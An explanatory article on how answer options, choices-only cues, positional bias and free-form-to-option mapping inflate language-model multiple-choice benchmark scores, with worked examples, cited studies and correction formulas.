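# How answer options, and the mapping of free-form answers onto them, inflate AI benchmark scores

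## How a multiple-choice score is produced, and what it means to call it inflated

A multiple-choice benchmark tests an AI system on a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time. The system picks an answer to each question, a script compares it with the one the question's author marked as correct, and the share of matches is the system's accuracy. Developers quote this number in model announcements and on leaderboards, usually as a measure of knowledge or reasoning. It can overstate both because the list of answers may give the system information that it would lack in ordinary use. If the system writes its own answer and a second model matches it to an option on the list, the score can also be too high because the second model may match a wrong answer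 to the correct option.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a 1914 reading test from Kansas, and its spread to the machines that later scored answer sheets. AI researchers adopted it for much the same reason. Checking a letter against an answer key is fast and nearly free, whereas free-text answers are harder to grade because a correct one can take countless forms. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) still describes multiple choice as the dominant format for benchmarking language models.

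### The parts of an item

An item is one question with its options. Here is a simple one:

A laboratory freezer holds 240 samples. Staff discard 15% of them, then send 25% of the remainder to another laboratory. How many samples are left in the freezer?

- A. 51
- B. 96
- C. 153
- D. 204

The *stem* is the question text without its options. The *key* is the option marked as correct, here C, because discarding 15% of 240 samples leaves 204, and sending away a quarter of those leaves 153. The other options are *distractors*, and each matches a plausible mistake. Someone who forgets the second step gets 204, someone who reports the samples sent away gets 51, and someone who adds the two percentages, takes 40% of 240 and forgets to subtract gets 96.

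Another mistake leads to an answer that is not among the options. A system that adds the percentages and takes 40% off 240 incorrectly arrives at 144, which is 9 away from the correct answer and 48 away from the nearest distractor. Whether an evaluation gives credit for 144 depends on how it produces its score.

The steps from 240 to 153 are the *working*, meaning the reasoning, calculation or search that leads to a final answer. Researchers call it chain-of-thought reasoning when a language model writes out its working before it answers. Models once needed a prompt to do this, but *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) points out that current models do it unprompted because developers have trained them to. A *free-form answer* is one that the system writes without seeing the options.

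*Chance level* is the accuracy of uniform random guessing, 1/k for k options, so 25% here. Evaluators often rescale scores so that chance counts as zero. With chance level b, a raw score y becomes (y − b)/(1 − b), so 62.5% on four-option items becomes 50%. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes this rescaling as an option and sets scores below chance to zero.

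The rescaling removes the benefit of blind guessing, but a solver can also use the options to find the answer. In the freezer item, the staff remove less than 40% of the samples, so more than 144 remain. They also send away a quarter of what is left after the discards, so fewer than 180 remain. Only option C, 153, fits. A solver can also work backwards from an option. Dividing 153 by 0.75 gives 204, and dividing 204 by 0.85 gives 240, the starting number in the stem.

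A reader who hasn't seen the stem might still notice that 204 minus 51 is 153, and suspect that all three numbers come from one calculation ending at 153. An *option prior* is how likely an option looks to be the key before the solver uses the evidence the question should require. Evaluators can look for hints in the options with a *choices-only test*, which shows the system the options but not the stem.

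### Five ways to produce a score

Evaluators use at least five pipelines, all of which can produce a figure labelled "accuracy". The pipelines differ in who sees which information, and at what stage.

| Pipeline | The system under test sees | A second program or model sees | The working | The key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options first | Stem and options together | Extractor: the response | Written with the options in view | Used only in the final comparison |
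| Reason, then choose | Stem alone, then the options | Extractor: the response | Written before the options appear; the same model keeps it in view | Used only in the final comparison |
| Mapping | Stem alone | Mapper: the free-form answer and the options | Shown to the mapper or withheld, depending on the design | Among the mapper's options, unmarked |
| Comparison with a reference | Stem alone | Grader: the free-form answer and the reference, often the stem, no distractors | Not needed for the verdict | Given to the grader as the reference |
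| Likelihood scoring | Stem, with or without the options | Script: a probability for each option | None | Used only in the final comparison |

*Options first* is the ordinary exam format. Suppose the system adds the percentages and gets 144, which is not among the options. It may then recheck its steps and find the mistake, or it may choose 153 as the closest option, and the score is the same either way. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working on atmospheric-science problems often reached a badly wrong value and then selected the nearest option. In the clearest cases, they stated that their own value was not listed.

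An *extractor*, which is a rule or model, then finds the letter of the option that the response has already chosen. The extractor in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) is typical and simple. It looks for an option letter followed by punctuation and, if there is none, for a lone letter on the first line. It found no option in 1.5% of 345,600 responses, and those counted as incorrect. The researchers adopted these rules after a check against human labels showed that their automated judge gave too much credit on the multiple-choice items.

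In *reason, then choose*, the same model answers the question and then matches its answer to an option. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave models the question without the options, let them reason to a conclusion, and then showed them the options and required a single letter in reply. A model that has written 144 cannot redo the calculation in a one-letter reply, but it can still pick the option nearest to 144. The design is also unsuitable for reasoning models, which always write working before they answer, so they reason again once they see the options.

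In *mapping*, the system writes a free-form answer without choosing an option, and a second model, the *mapper*, assigns that answer to one of the options. *Mapped accuracy* is the share of questions on which the mapper's option is the key. Unlike an extractor, which locates a choice the system made, a mapper makes the choice itself. Given "144" and the four numbers, a mapper that has to pick one will very likely pick C. Some designs allow *abstention*, a verdict that no option matches the answer, so that 144 can be counted as an error.

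Designs also differ in what the mapper receives. BixBench, a benchmark of data-analysis problems in computational biology, originally gave the mapper the system's executed analysis along with the answer. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, gave it only the answer and the options.

*Comparison with a reference* uses no distractors. It is called *answer matching* when the grader decides whether the free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. For prose, the grader is usually a *judge*, a model that rates how correct a free-form answer is. Nananukul and Kejriwal, for instance, had one model apply a fixed rubric to free-text medical answers. A judge can also work without a reference answer, but this is harder, because it must then determine for itself whether the response is right.

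Numerical answers can be graded with a simple rule. Ran and colleagues required models to write a program, executed it, and accepted any output within 5% of the reference value. Under that rule, 144 fails because it is 5.9% below 153. They also regraded at 10% and 20%, either of which would accept 144. Free-form grading can therefore be lenient too, but here the tolerance is a stated number that readers can check.

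*Likelihood scoring* involves no written answer at all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a script can compute how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt. Qian and colleagues write the score of option i as

ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(aᵢʲ | x, aᵢ^{<j}),

where x is the prompt and aᵢʲ is the j-th token of the option's text. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. In the *cloze* version the prompt holds only the stem (and its passage, if there is one), and the script scores the full text of each option. The model never sees the alternatives, so, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes, their order cannot matter. In the *lettered* version the prompt lists all the options and the script compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". A hybrid lists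 the options without labels and scores their full text.

Cloze scores need correction because every extra token lowers the sum and some strings are common regardless of the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the second problem as a confusion between how likely a text is as an answer and how likely it is as language. The usual remedies are dividing ℓᵢ by the option's length or subtracting log P(aᵢ), the option's log-probability without the question.

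Researchers tolerate this because likelihood scoring gives usable results on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, an advantage that *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out. It cannot be used on closed models whose probabilities are unavailable, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses generated text for those. It also gives the model no chance to work through a problem before answering. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared cloze verdicts on hard mathematics problems with verdicts on the same model's written answers. Agreement was 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

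### Choosing and producing

Chandak and colleagues formalize the difference between producing an answer and choosing one. Let F be the system, Q the stem and A_Q the set of all correct answers to Q. The system produces a correct answer if F(Q) belongs to A_Q. In a multiple-choice test, the system receives Q together with the key a and the distractors w₁, …, wₙ, and succeeds if F(Q, {a, w₁, …, wₙ}) = a. It now has to tell one correct string from a few incorrect ones, and it can use any feature that separates them, even one unrelated to the question.

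*Inflation* is the part of a score that would disappear if the system had to produce the answer unaided. A score is inflated only relative to a claim about what it measures. A score of 90% can accurately measure how often a system chooses the right option while overstating how often it can produce the answer itself. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills on 850 pairs of responses to questions about that day's news. The chatbots picked the right option out of five 86.9% of the time, but wrote a correct answer themselves 70% to 71% of the time, depending on which of three judges did the grading. Both figures are sound, but a developer who wrote that these chatbots "answer 87% of news questions correctly" would overstate how often they can answer unaided by about 16 points.

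A multiple-choice score may be close to the right measure for systems that mainly choose among options, such as those that rank search results or grade other systems' answers. But most people who ask an AI system a question have no list of options to give it. Someone who wants to know how many samples are left in a freezer, for example, doesn't have four numbers that include the right one. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only 7.2% of queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare things, and nearly all called for free-form text. Yet 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple-choice, as were 32% of those in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite. So when a benchmark score is used as a measure of usefulness, the claim is nearly always about the system's ability to produce an answer without being given options.

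Inflation does not account for the whole gap between multiple-choice and free-form scores. Some questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following…"), and others have several good answers, of which the question's author listed only one. A system can fail such questions in free form even if it has the knowledge they were meant to test. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in their sample because they were not specific enough to grade in free form.

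### Options, mapping and memory

Scores can be inflated in two ways. First, the options can give the system information while it is still choosing. This requires a pipeline in which the system sees the options: options first, the last step of reason-then-choose, or the lettered and hybrid forms of likelihood scoring. Second, the mapping step can introduce errors after the system has finished. A system that never saw the options and answered 144 can still receive credit for 153. When Weidener and colleagues had a judge compare their system's free-form answers with the reference solutions, 48.8% passed. When a mapper that could not abstain assigned the same answers to options, accuracy was 64.4%. The 15.6-point difference arose entirely in the scoring.

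These problems need different remedies. Better distractors give a system less to exploit, but they don't stop a mapper from rounding 144 to the nearest option. Spacing the distractors further apart could even make the rounding easier.

Balepur and colleagues treat memorised test questions as a separate problem from shortcuts in the options. Benchmarks circulate online and end up in training data. A model that saw the freezer question in training may recall "153" with or without the options, so removing the options may not remove this part of its score. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing twelve models only the options of medical exam questions and asking them to reconstruct the stem. The best model managed this for 26.8% of questions and the weakest for 9.3%. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options present and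 by 14.5 points without them.

Some of that advantage may come from easy questions rather than remembered ones, since a model can also infer a stem from distinctive options. Most of the models' correct answers also came on questions they could not reconstruct. But the advantage on familiar questions grew when the options were removed, so a small drop in accuracy without the options doesn't rule out a leak.

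## Testing what the options give away by themselves

If the options gave no clue to the correct answer, a system taking a choices-only test could at best score slightly above chance, by always choosing the letter that is most often correct (the *majority baseline*). A higher score means that the options are informative or that the system has memorized the test.

The result of a choices-only test depends on the solver. A fixed rule, such as choosing the longest option, finds only the simplest clues. A language model finds more, and a model trained on options from the same benchmark can find even more. A benchmark that passes the test with a weak solver may therefore fail it with a stronger one.

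### Rules that need no model

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tests five fixed rules for choosing an answer on benchmarks of questions about videos: choose the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the stem, the one least like the others, or the one most like the others. The word-overlap rule uses the stem only to count matching words.

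Here is an item with badly matched options:

Why does the laboratory keep its enzymes at −80 °C?

- A. To stop the enzymes from freezing
- B. To stop the enzymes from dissolving
- C. To stop the enzymes from evaporating
- D. Low temperature slows the reactions that degrade proteins

The odd-one-out rule needs a measure of how alike two options are. Piercy and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, which for single words is the number of distinct words that both options contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Options A and B share five words out of seven, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. Options A and D share only "the", out of 13 words, which gives 0.08. The average similarity to the other three options is 0.50 for each of A, B and C, and 0.08 for D. The rule chooses D, which is the key. (Piercy and colleagues also count short phrases, but that doesn't change the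 choice here.)

The longest-option rule also selects D, which has 57 characters while the others have 33 to 36. The other rules fail. Option A is the shortest, and A, B and C tie on both overlap with the stem and similarity to the other options. When options tie, a rule gets the average credit for picking among them at random, which is zero here because none of them is the key. An author can easily write an item like this without noticing, by explaining the key in full and then filling in one template three times for the distractors.

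On the six video benchmarks, the best of five rules scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. Piercy and colleagues picked the best rule separately for each benchmark, after seeing the scores, so someone who chose one rule in advance would do worse.

Other benchmarks give away far more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, used many paraphrases of the same wrong answer as distractors. *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, explains that they had written these paraphrases to help grade free-form responses. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer, so a solver can rule out both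 without seeing the question. Raman and colleagues note that a decision tree can score almost 80% on TruthfulQA this way if each rule is applied perfectly. When a language model applied the rules, the tree scored about 67%, still around three times chance.

A rule can also use a benchmark's training questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) tested such a rule on MedMCQA, a large collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Drug and organ names recur as answers, and 64.5% of the training questions share their answer with at least one other question. Choosing whichever option was most often correct in the training set scored 28.1% on new questions, against 25.0% for chance.

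Mantha also ran a control that other evaluators could copy. He tested a model trained to match questions with answers, pairing each question with the options from a different question. A model that relied on patterns in the options alone would still have scored above chance, because the options had not changed. His model's score fell to chance, so it had been using the questions.

### Prompting a model with the options alone

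Researchers had long trained models on partial inputs to find flaws in datasets. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was the first paper to show that large language models can do well on the options alone without being trained on them, given only a few solved examples in the prompt. It tested four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on three benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5% without seeing the scene it had to continue.

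They then looked for an explanation, starting with memorisation. They restored the stem and removed all differences between the options, by replacing all four with the correct answer's text, leaving them blank, or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well on these prompts, and the models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This is evidence that the models hadn't memorised the letters. They could still have remembered the text of an answer, which would help in the choices-only test but not when all four options are identical.

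Next came option priors. A model might simply find some statements more believable than others, or it might compare the options with one another, which the researchers call *group dynamics*. To separate these, they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They converted the verdicts to a four-option score as follows, where T is the set of options the model called correct:

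- 0.25 if T is empty, as for a random guess
- 0 if T contains options but not the key
- 1/|T| if T contains the key

A model that approves two options, one of them correct, therefore gets 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options helped them. Results on HellaSwag were mixed. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, which suggests that they relied mainly on priors about single options. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so an option's style alone may reveal whether it is correct.

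The last test checked whether models can work out the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that would fit the options, and then to answer it. Models scored about as well this way as with the ordinary choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the benchmark lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written. The researchers also read a sample of LLaMA's questions on ARC. Among 43 cases where LLaMA chose the key and its question was answerable, 42% of the questions had the same meaning as the original, while none of its questions matched when it chose a distractor.

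### Letting the model reason over the options

Those models answered with only a letter. Raman and colleagues repeated the choices-only test with 27 models and let them reason before answering. Most beat chance, and Qwen3-32B did best, at 13 points above it. The weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning one, and harder distractors did not remove the difference. With scores rescaled for chance, reasoning models did better when shown only the ten options in MMLU-Pro, a harder extension of MMLU, than non-reasoning models did when shown only MMLU's four.

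This compares different models, so it doesn't show that the reasoning itself made the difference. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested this more directly in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* by running the same 12 models with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations, and it helped much more often when the models also saw the question. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised its choices-only score only slightly. Absolute scores were still high, with GPT-5 choosing the correct answer on ARC 55.7% of the time from the options alone.

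The working that these models write gives some idea of how they do it. The researchers read 180 traces from three models on ARC and sorted the strategies into five kinds:

- recalling a fact that makes one option true
- discarding options that are false in themselves
- noticing a pattern among the options
- guessing the original question
- using a shallow cue, as when a model chose "1.5" for being the messiest number

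Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct option, its guess had the same meaning as the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option.

A trace may not reflect what determined the answer. The researchers ran several checks, including one in which they planted obvious cues, such as duplicate options, and found that these cues did appear in the traces. They still treat the traces only as soft evidence.

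One ARC item shows how an evaluator can use such traces to repair test items. The question is what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro singled out the engine as the one that doesn't belong in a kitchen, and so answered correctly. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. The model then picked the glass bottle as the outlier and got the item wrong.

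Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that choices-only success is not always a flaw, because guessing a missing question and then answering it takes real skill. But a choices-only score mixes this strategy with others that matter more for inflation. Guessing the question can't inflate an ordinary multiple-choice score, because the question is already visible. Discarding false options and spotting the outlier still work when the question is visible, but neither helps when someone asks a model an open question, however much skill it takes.

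### Training a classifier on the options

The strongest test trains a model on a benchmark's options, with the correct ones marked, then tries it on new items from the same benchmark. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) did this with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, using six features of an answer's text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens and how varied its vocabulary is. On the newer two-option version of TruthfulQA, the classifier scored 68.9%, where chance is 50%. Negation was the main clue, since a quarter of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones.

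Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to choose the correct answer from the options alone. They used the benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half. The last column rescales the scores so that chance performance is zero.

| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone | Rescaled |
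|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (two options) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (filtered HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The MMMU-Pro result was obtained without the image or the question. GoldenSwag, a selection of the better HellaSwag items, shows the risk of relying on weaker tests. A model prompted with the options alone scores lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher.

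Several of the leakier benchmarks have distractors written by a language model. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using additional distractors that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. This lowers the chance level from 25% to 10%, but if the new distractors share a style that the key lacks, a classifier can learn to recognise and discard them. A classifier that discarded all six, and then did as well on the remaining four options as Chandak and colleagues' classifier did on MMLU, would score 39%. Theirs scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is rough, because MMLU-Pro also dropped many of MMLU's easier questions, but it fits the idea that the extra options added little protection against this kind of classifier.

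Options can give away the key even when one author writes them all. The YourBench tool has a language model write the question, the key and the distractors from a source document. The trained classifier scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, compared with 39% on the real MMLU. This may be because the model can take the key from the document but has to invent the distractors, which could make the key more specific or more natural than the rest.

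A trained score is a lower bound on how far the options can be told apart. Take a two-option benchmark in which the key comes first half of the time. Let P be the distribution of option pairs with the key first, and Q the distribution of pairs with the key second. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above

½ (1 + TV(P, Q)),

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An accuracy of 83% on TruthfulQA v2 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.66, apart from sampling error. The true distance may be larger, since a bigger model or more training items might find clues that this classifier missed. For the same reason, a low score can't prove that a set of options is clean.

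The trained score is also a poor guide to how a model behaves without training on the benchmark. Qwen3-4B scored 41% from MMLU-Pro's options alone after fine-tuning, but 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it. The higher score reflects how much the benchmark's options give away, while the lower one is closer to what this model would pick up on its own. Training a model on similar exam questions could still move its score towards the higher figure.

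### Withholding the video

For a question about a video, an evaluator can remove the video and keep the stem and options. Piercy and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which accepts video directly, and averaged the no-video results over five runs.

| Benchmark | Chance | Best of five rules | No video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
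| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

Without seeing any video frames, the model kept about half of its accuracy on average, though guessing would also achieve much of that. Counting only accuracy above chance, it kept 29%, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. Replacing the video with a black screen gave similar results.

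These figures measure more than what the options reveal, because the model also saw the stem. Someone who reads that a man in a kitchen picked up a knife can guess, without seeing any options, that he was about to cut something. To separate general knowledge from clues in the options, an evaluator would also need to run the model on the options alone.

Piercy and colleagues report a "no question" condition, in which scores are close to chance on all six benchmarks. This condition hides the options along with the question, so the model sees only the video and an instruction to reply with a letter. It can therefore detect only a preference for certain letters that happens to match the answer key. The researchers write that removing the question eliminates most of the advantage the model had without the video, but because the condition also removes the options, the result can't show whether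 that advantage came from the question or the options.

QBench-Video's scoring script gave one no-video run 17.3%, far below chance. The model had put its letters in parentheses in 562 of 868 answers, and the script did not accept them. With a more tolerant extractor, the same answers scored 50.8%. A choices-only or no-video score near or below chance may reflect a formatting failure, so evaluators should read some of the raw responses before they conclude that a benchmark doesn't give away its answers.

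### Letters and positions

A system can also gain from the correct option's position or letter, regardless of the options' content. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated this effect with NonsenseQA, a benchmark whose questions and options are random words. One option is arbitrarily marked correct, so knowledge cannot help. Of thirteen open models, several scored above 95%, where chance is 25%. Such scores are possible only if the correct option's letter or position follows a pattern that the model can pick up, and the solved examples in the prompt supplied one. For instance, if the previous five answers were all A, a model leaned towards A.

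Their remedy is to put the same dash in front of every option and ask the model to write out the answer in full. A small text-similarity model then finds the option closest to that answer. Under this procedure, most of the models that had scored 95% on nonsense fell to about 25%. On real benchmarks, average accuracy dropped only slightly, while its variance across option orders fell by two-thirds.

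These biases are easier to control than clues in the wording, because an evaluator can shuffle the options, balance the letters in the examples, or leave the examples out. Without such a pattern in the prompt, the effect may be small. When Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options or replaced the letters with numbers, no benchmark's score changed by more than 1.3 points, although in half of the comparisons the confidence intervals included slightly larger effects.

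Likelihood scoring has a similar problem, since some option texts are probable whatever the question. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2026) uses the term *choice sensitivity* for decisions that depend more on the options than on understanding the question. It found that superficial features of the options can distort both raw and length-normalised log-likelihood. Its alternative, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), isolates the question's effect on an option's probability. This resembles the correction described earlier, which subtracts an option's log-probability without the question. NPSQ scores stayed stable when the researchers modified the options.

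### When an inflated score overstates danger

On some safety benchmarks, a high score is a warning. WMDP-Bio, for example, measures knowledge that could serve as a proxy for the ability to help with a biological attack. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether removing such material from training data would keep a model from learning it, so they needed a test that measured knowledge rather than skill at guessing.

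Three models shown only the answer options scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the chance level. The top score came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP's release, so a leaked test is an unlikely explanation. All three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 14%. The larger overlap suggests that something about those questions helped the models pick the correct answer.

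O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version. A model they had trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full benchmark and 43.2% on the robust version. About a third of its apparent hazardous knowledge, measured as its score above chance, disappeared. Their strongest data filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full benchmark but by 8.5 points on the robust version. A regulator or developer relying on the full benchmark would have overestimated both the danger and the filter's effect.

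Clues in the options don't account for the whole drop, though. On the 405 guessable questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strongly filtered one 49.1%. Both models had learned from the same kinds of ordinary text, so the filtered one should have been about as good at spotting a long or unusual option. The 24-point difference suggests that many of these questions do test biology, and that the three models had sometimes picked the correct option because they recognised it as a true statement. Removing every question that a model can guess from its options therefore also removes some easy knowledge questions, so the remaining set is harder as well as having fewer such clues.

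### Whether models use the clues when they can see the question

In a choices-only test, a model has to rely on the answer options because it can't see the question. Its success doesn't show that it answers the same way when the question is there. Similarly, a student who could guess half of an exam from the options may still answer it by knowing the material.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a *contrast set*, which consists of pairs of questions with the same options but different correct answers. With the options "the sun" and "the rain", one question might ask what dries a wet pavement and the other what made it wet. A solver that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one right, so it can't score above 50%.

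Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so the researchers searched for them among 7,611 commonsense questions from six existing datasets. They linked two questions if the key of each had nearly the same meaning as a distractor of the other. They then selected the largest possible set of links in which no question appeared twice, which gave 820 questions. The distractors are plausible because each came from an author who had thought it suitable for a similar question.

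They ranked 12 models by accuracy on the original questions and again on the contrast set. A model that owed its high rank to clues in the options should have dropped in the second ranking, but none dropped markedly. Kendall's τ between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Most of these models had beaten chance when given only the options.

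This is good evidence that the ability to exploit options did not determine which of these models ranked highest. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the ranking would have stayed the same if clues in the options had raised every model's score by ten points. The contrast set also has only two options per question, which gives models less to compare, and all of its questions test commonsense. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out their reasoning, so they had little opportunity to examine the options.

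*Judging by the Cover* gives similar support from TruthfulQA, with the same limitation. Its cleaning procedure removed pairs until the six-feature classifier was close to chance, which left 476 of 790 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked similarly on those pairs and on the full set, with a correlation of 0.915. The clues did matter for classifiers trained on the benchmark. On 131 misconception questions whose false answers had the features typical of true ones, a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored only 26.7% after training on the full TruthfulQA, because it had learned the style of true answers, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned version.

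TruthfulQA's creators also argue that if models had been using the odd-one-out trick, they should have done better on the original version, with its many paraphrased distractors, than on the new two-option version. Nearly all models did better on the new one. But guessing alone would produce that result. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would average 80% with two options and 68% with five. The trick could have raised the five-option score by several points and still left it below the two-option score.

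How much clues in the options can inflate a score depends mostly on how often the model would fail without them. Suppose the clues let a model solve half of the questions it could not otherwise answer. A model that can produce 90% of the answers unaided would score 95%, and one that can produce 40% would score 70%. The clues would therefore add 5 points to the first model's score and 30 to the second's, even though both models might score the same on a choices-only test.

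## Comparing scores with and without the options

A choices-only test measures how well a system can answer from the options alone. To measure how much the options help when the system can also read the question, evaluators run it on the same questions twice, once with the options and once without them, and compare the two accuracies.

The system can then get each question right both times, wrong both times, right only with the options, or right only without them. The gap between the two accuracies is the share of questions it gets right only with the options, minus the share it gets right only without them. Questions of both these kinds occur. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, read through five models' answers to maths and logic problems. Some models had worked out the correct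 answer and then picked the wrong option, for instance after a slip in converting units. The gap can therefore be small even when many results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### How options help a system that can read the question

The freezer item showed that a solver can eliminate options or work backwards from them. Elimination can save most of the work, as in this item:

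What is 37 × 43?

- A. 1,171
- B. 1,591
- C. 1,597
- D. 2,011

The last digits, 7 and 3, multiply to 21, so the product must end in 1, which rules out C. Both numbers are close to 40, so the product is near 1,600, which rules out A and D. Without the options, the same two observations would leave 1,581, 1,591, 1,601 and several other numbers, so the solver would have to multiply.

Other questions are hard to solve forwards but easy to check:

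At what yearly interest rate does a deposit of $1,000 grow to about $1,500 in six years?

- A. 5%
- B. 6%
- C. 7%
- D. 8%

Solving this directly means taking the sixth root of 1.5. A solver who works backwards only has to try the listed rates. Six years at 6% gives $1,419, at 7% $1,501, and at 8% $1,587, so the answer is C. Raman and colleagues call this approach "plug-and-chug".

Options can also warn a system that it has made a mistake:

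How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3?

- A. 33
- B. 50
- C. 67
- D. 74

Fifty of these numbers are divisible by 2 and 33 are divisible by 3, so a careless solver adds the two counts and gets 83. Since 83 is not among the options, the solver rechecks, finds that it counted the 16 multiples of 6 twice, and arrives at 67. Without the options, it would have answered 83. The options would not have revealed the mistake if 83 had been one of them.

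Song and colleagues saw models recalculate in this way when the last option was "Something else", which was the correct answer to some problems. When their result was not listed, some models recalculated repeatedly to make it match one of the listed numbers. Recalculating led them away from a correct result in those cases, but it would help a model whose first result was wrong.

You can't tell from a letter alone which of these things happened. In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Raman and colleagues add that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made.

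### Allowing for lucky guesses

Part of any gap comes from lucky guesses, which Raman and colleagues subtract with this formula:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy in free form, and k is the number of options. To see what E measures, imagine a system that picks the key on every question it can answer unaided and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy with options is

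A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT · (k − 1)/k.

Subtracting this from A_MC gives the formula above. E is therefore the accuracy with options minus the free-form score topped up by random guessing.

Suppose a system scores 0.90 with four options and 0.60 in free form. Then

E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

Topping up the score for guessing gives the same result. Of every 100 questions, the system can answer 60 without the options, and guessing on the other 40 would add 10, for a total of 70. With the options, it gets 90 right. Guessing can explain 10 points of the 30-point gap between 60 and 90.

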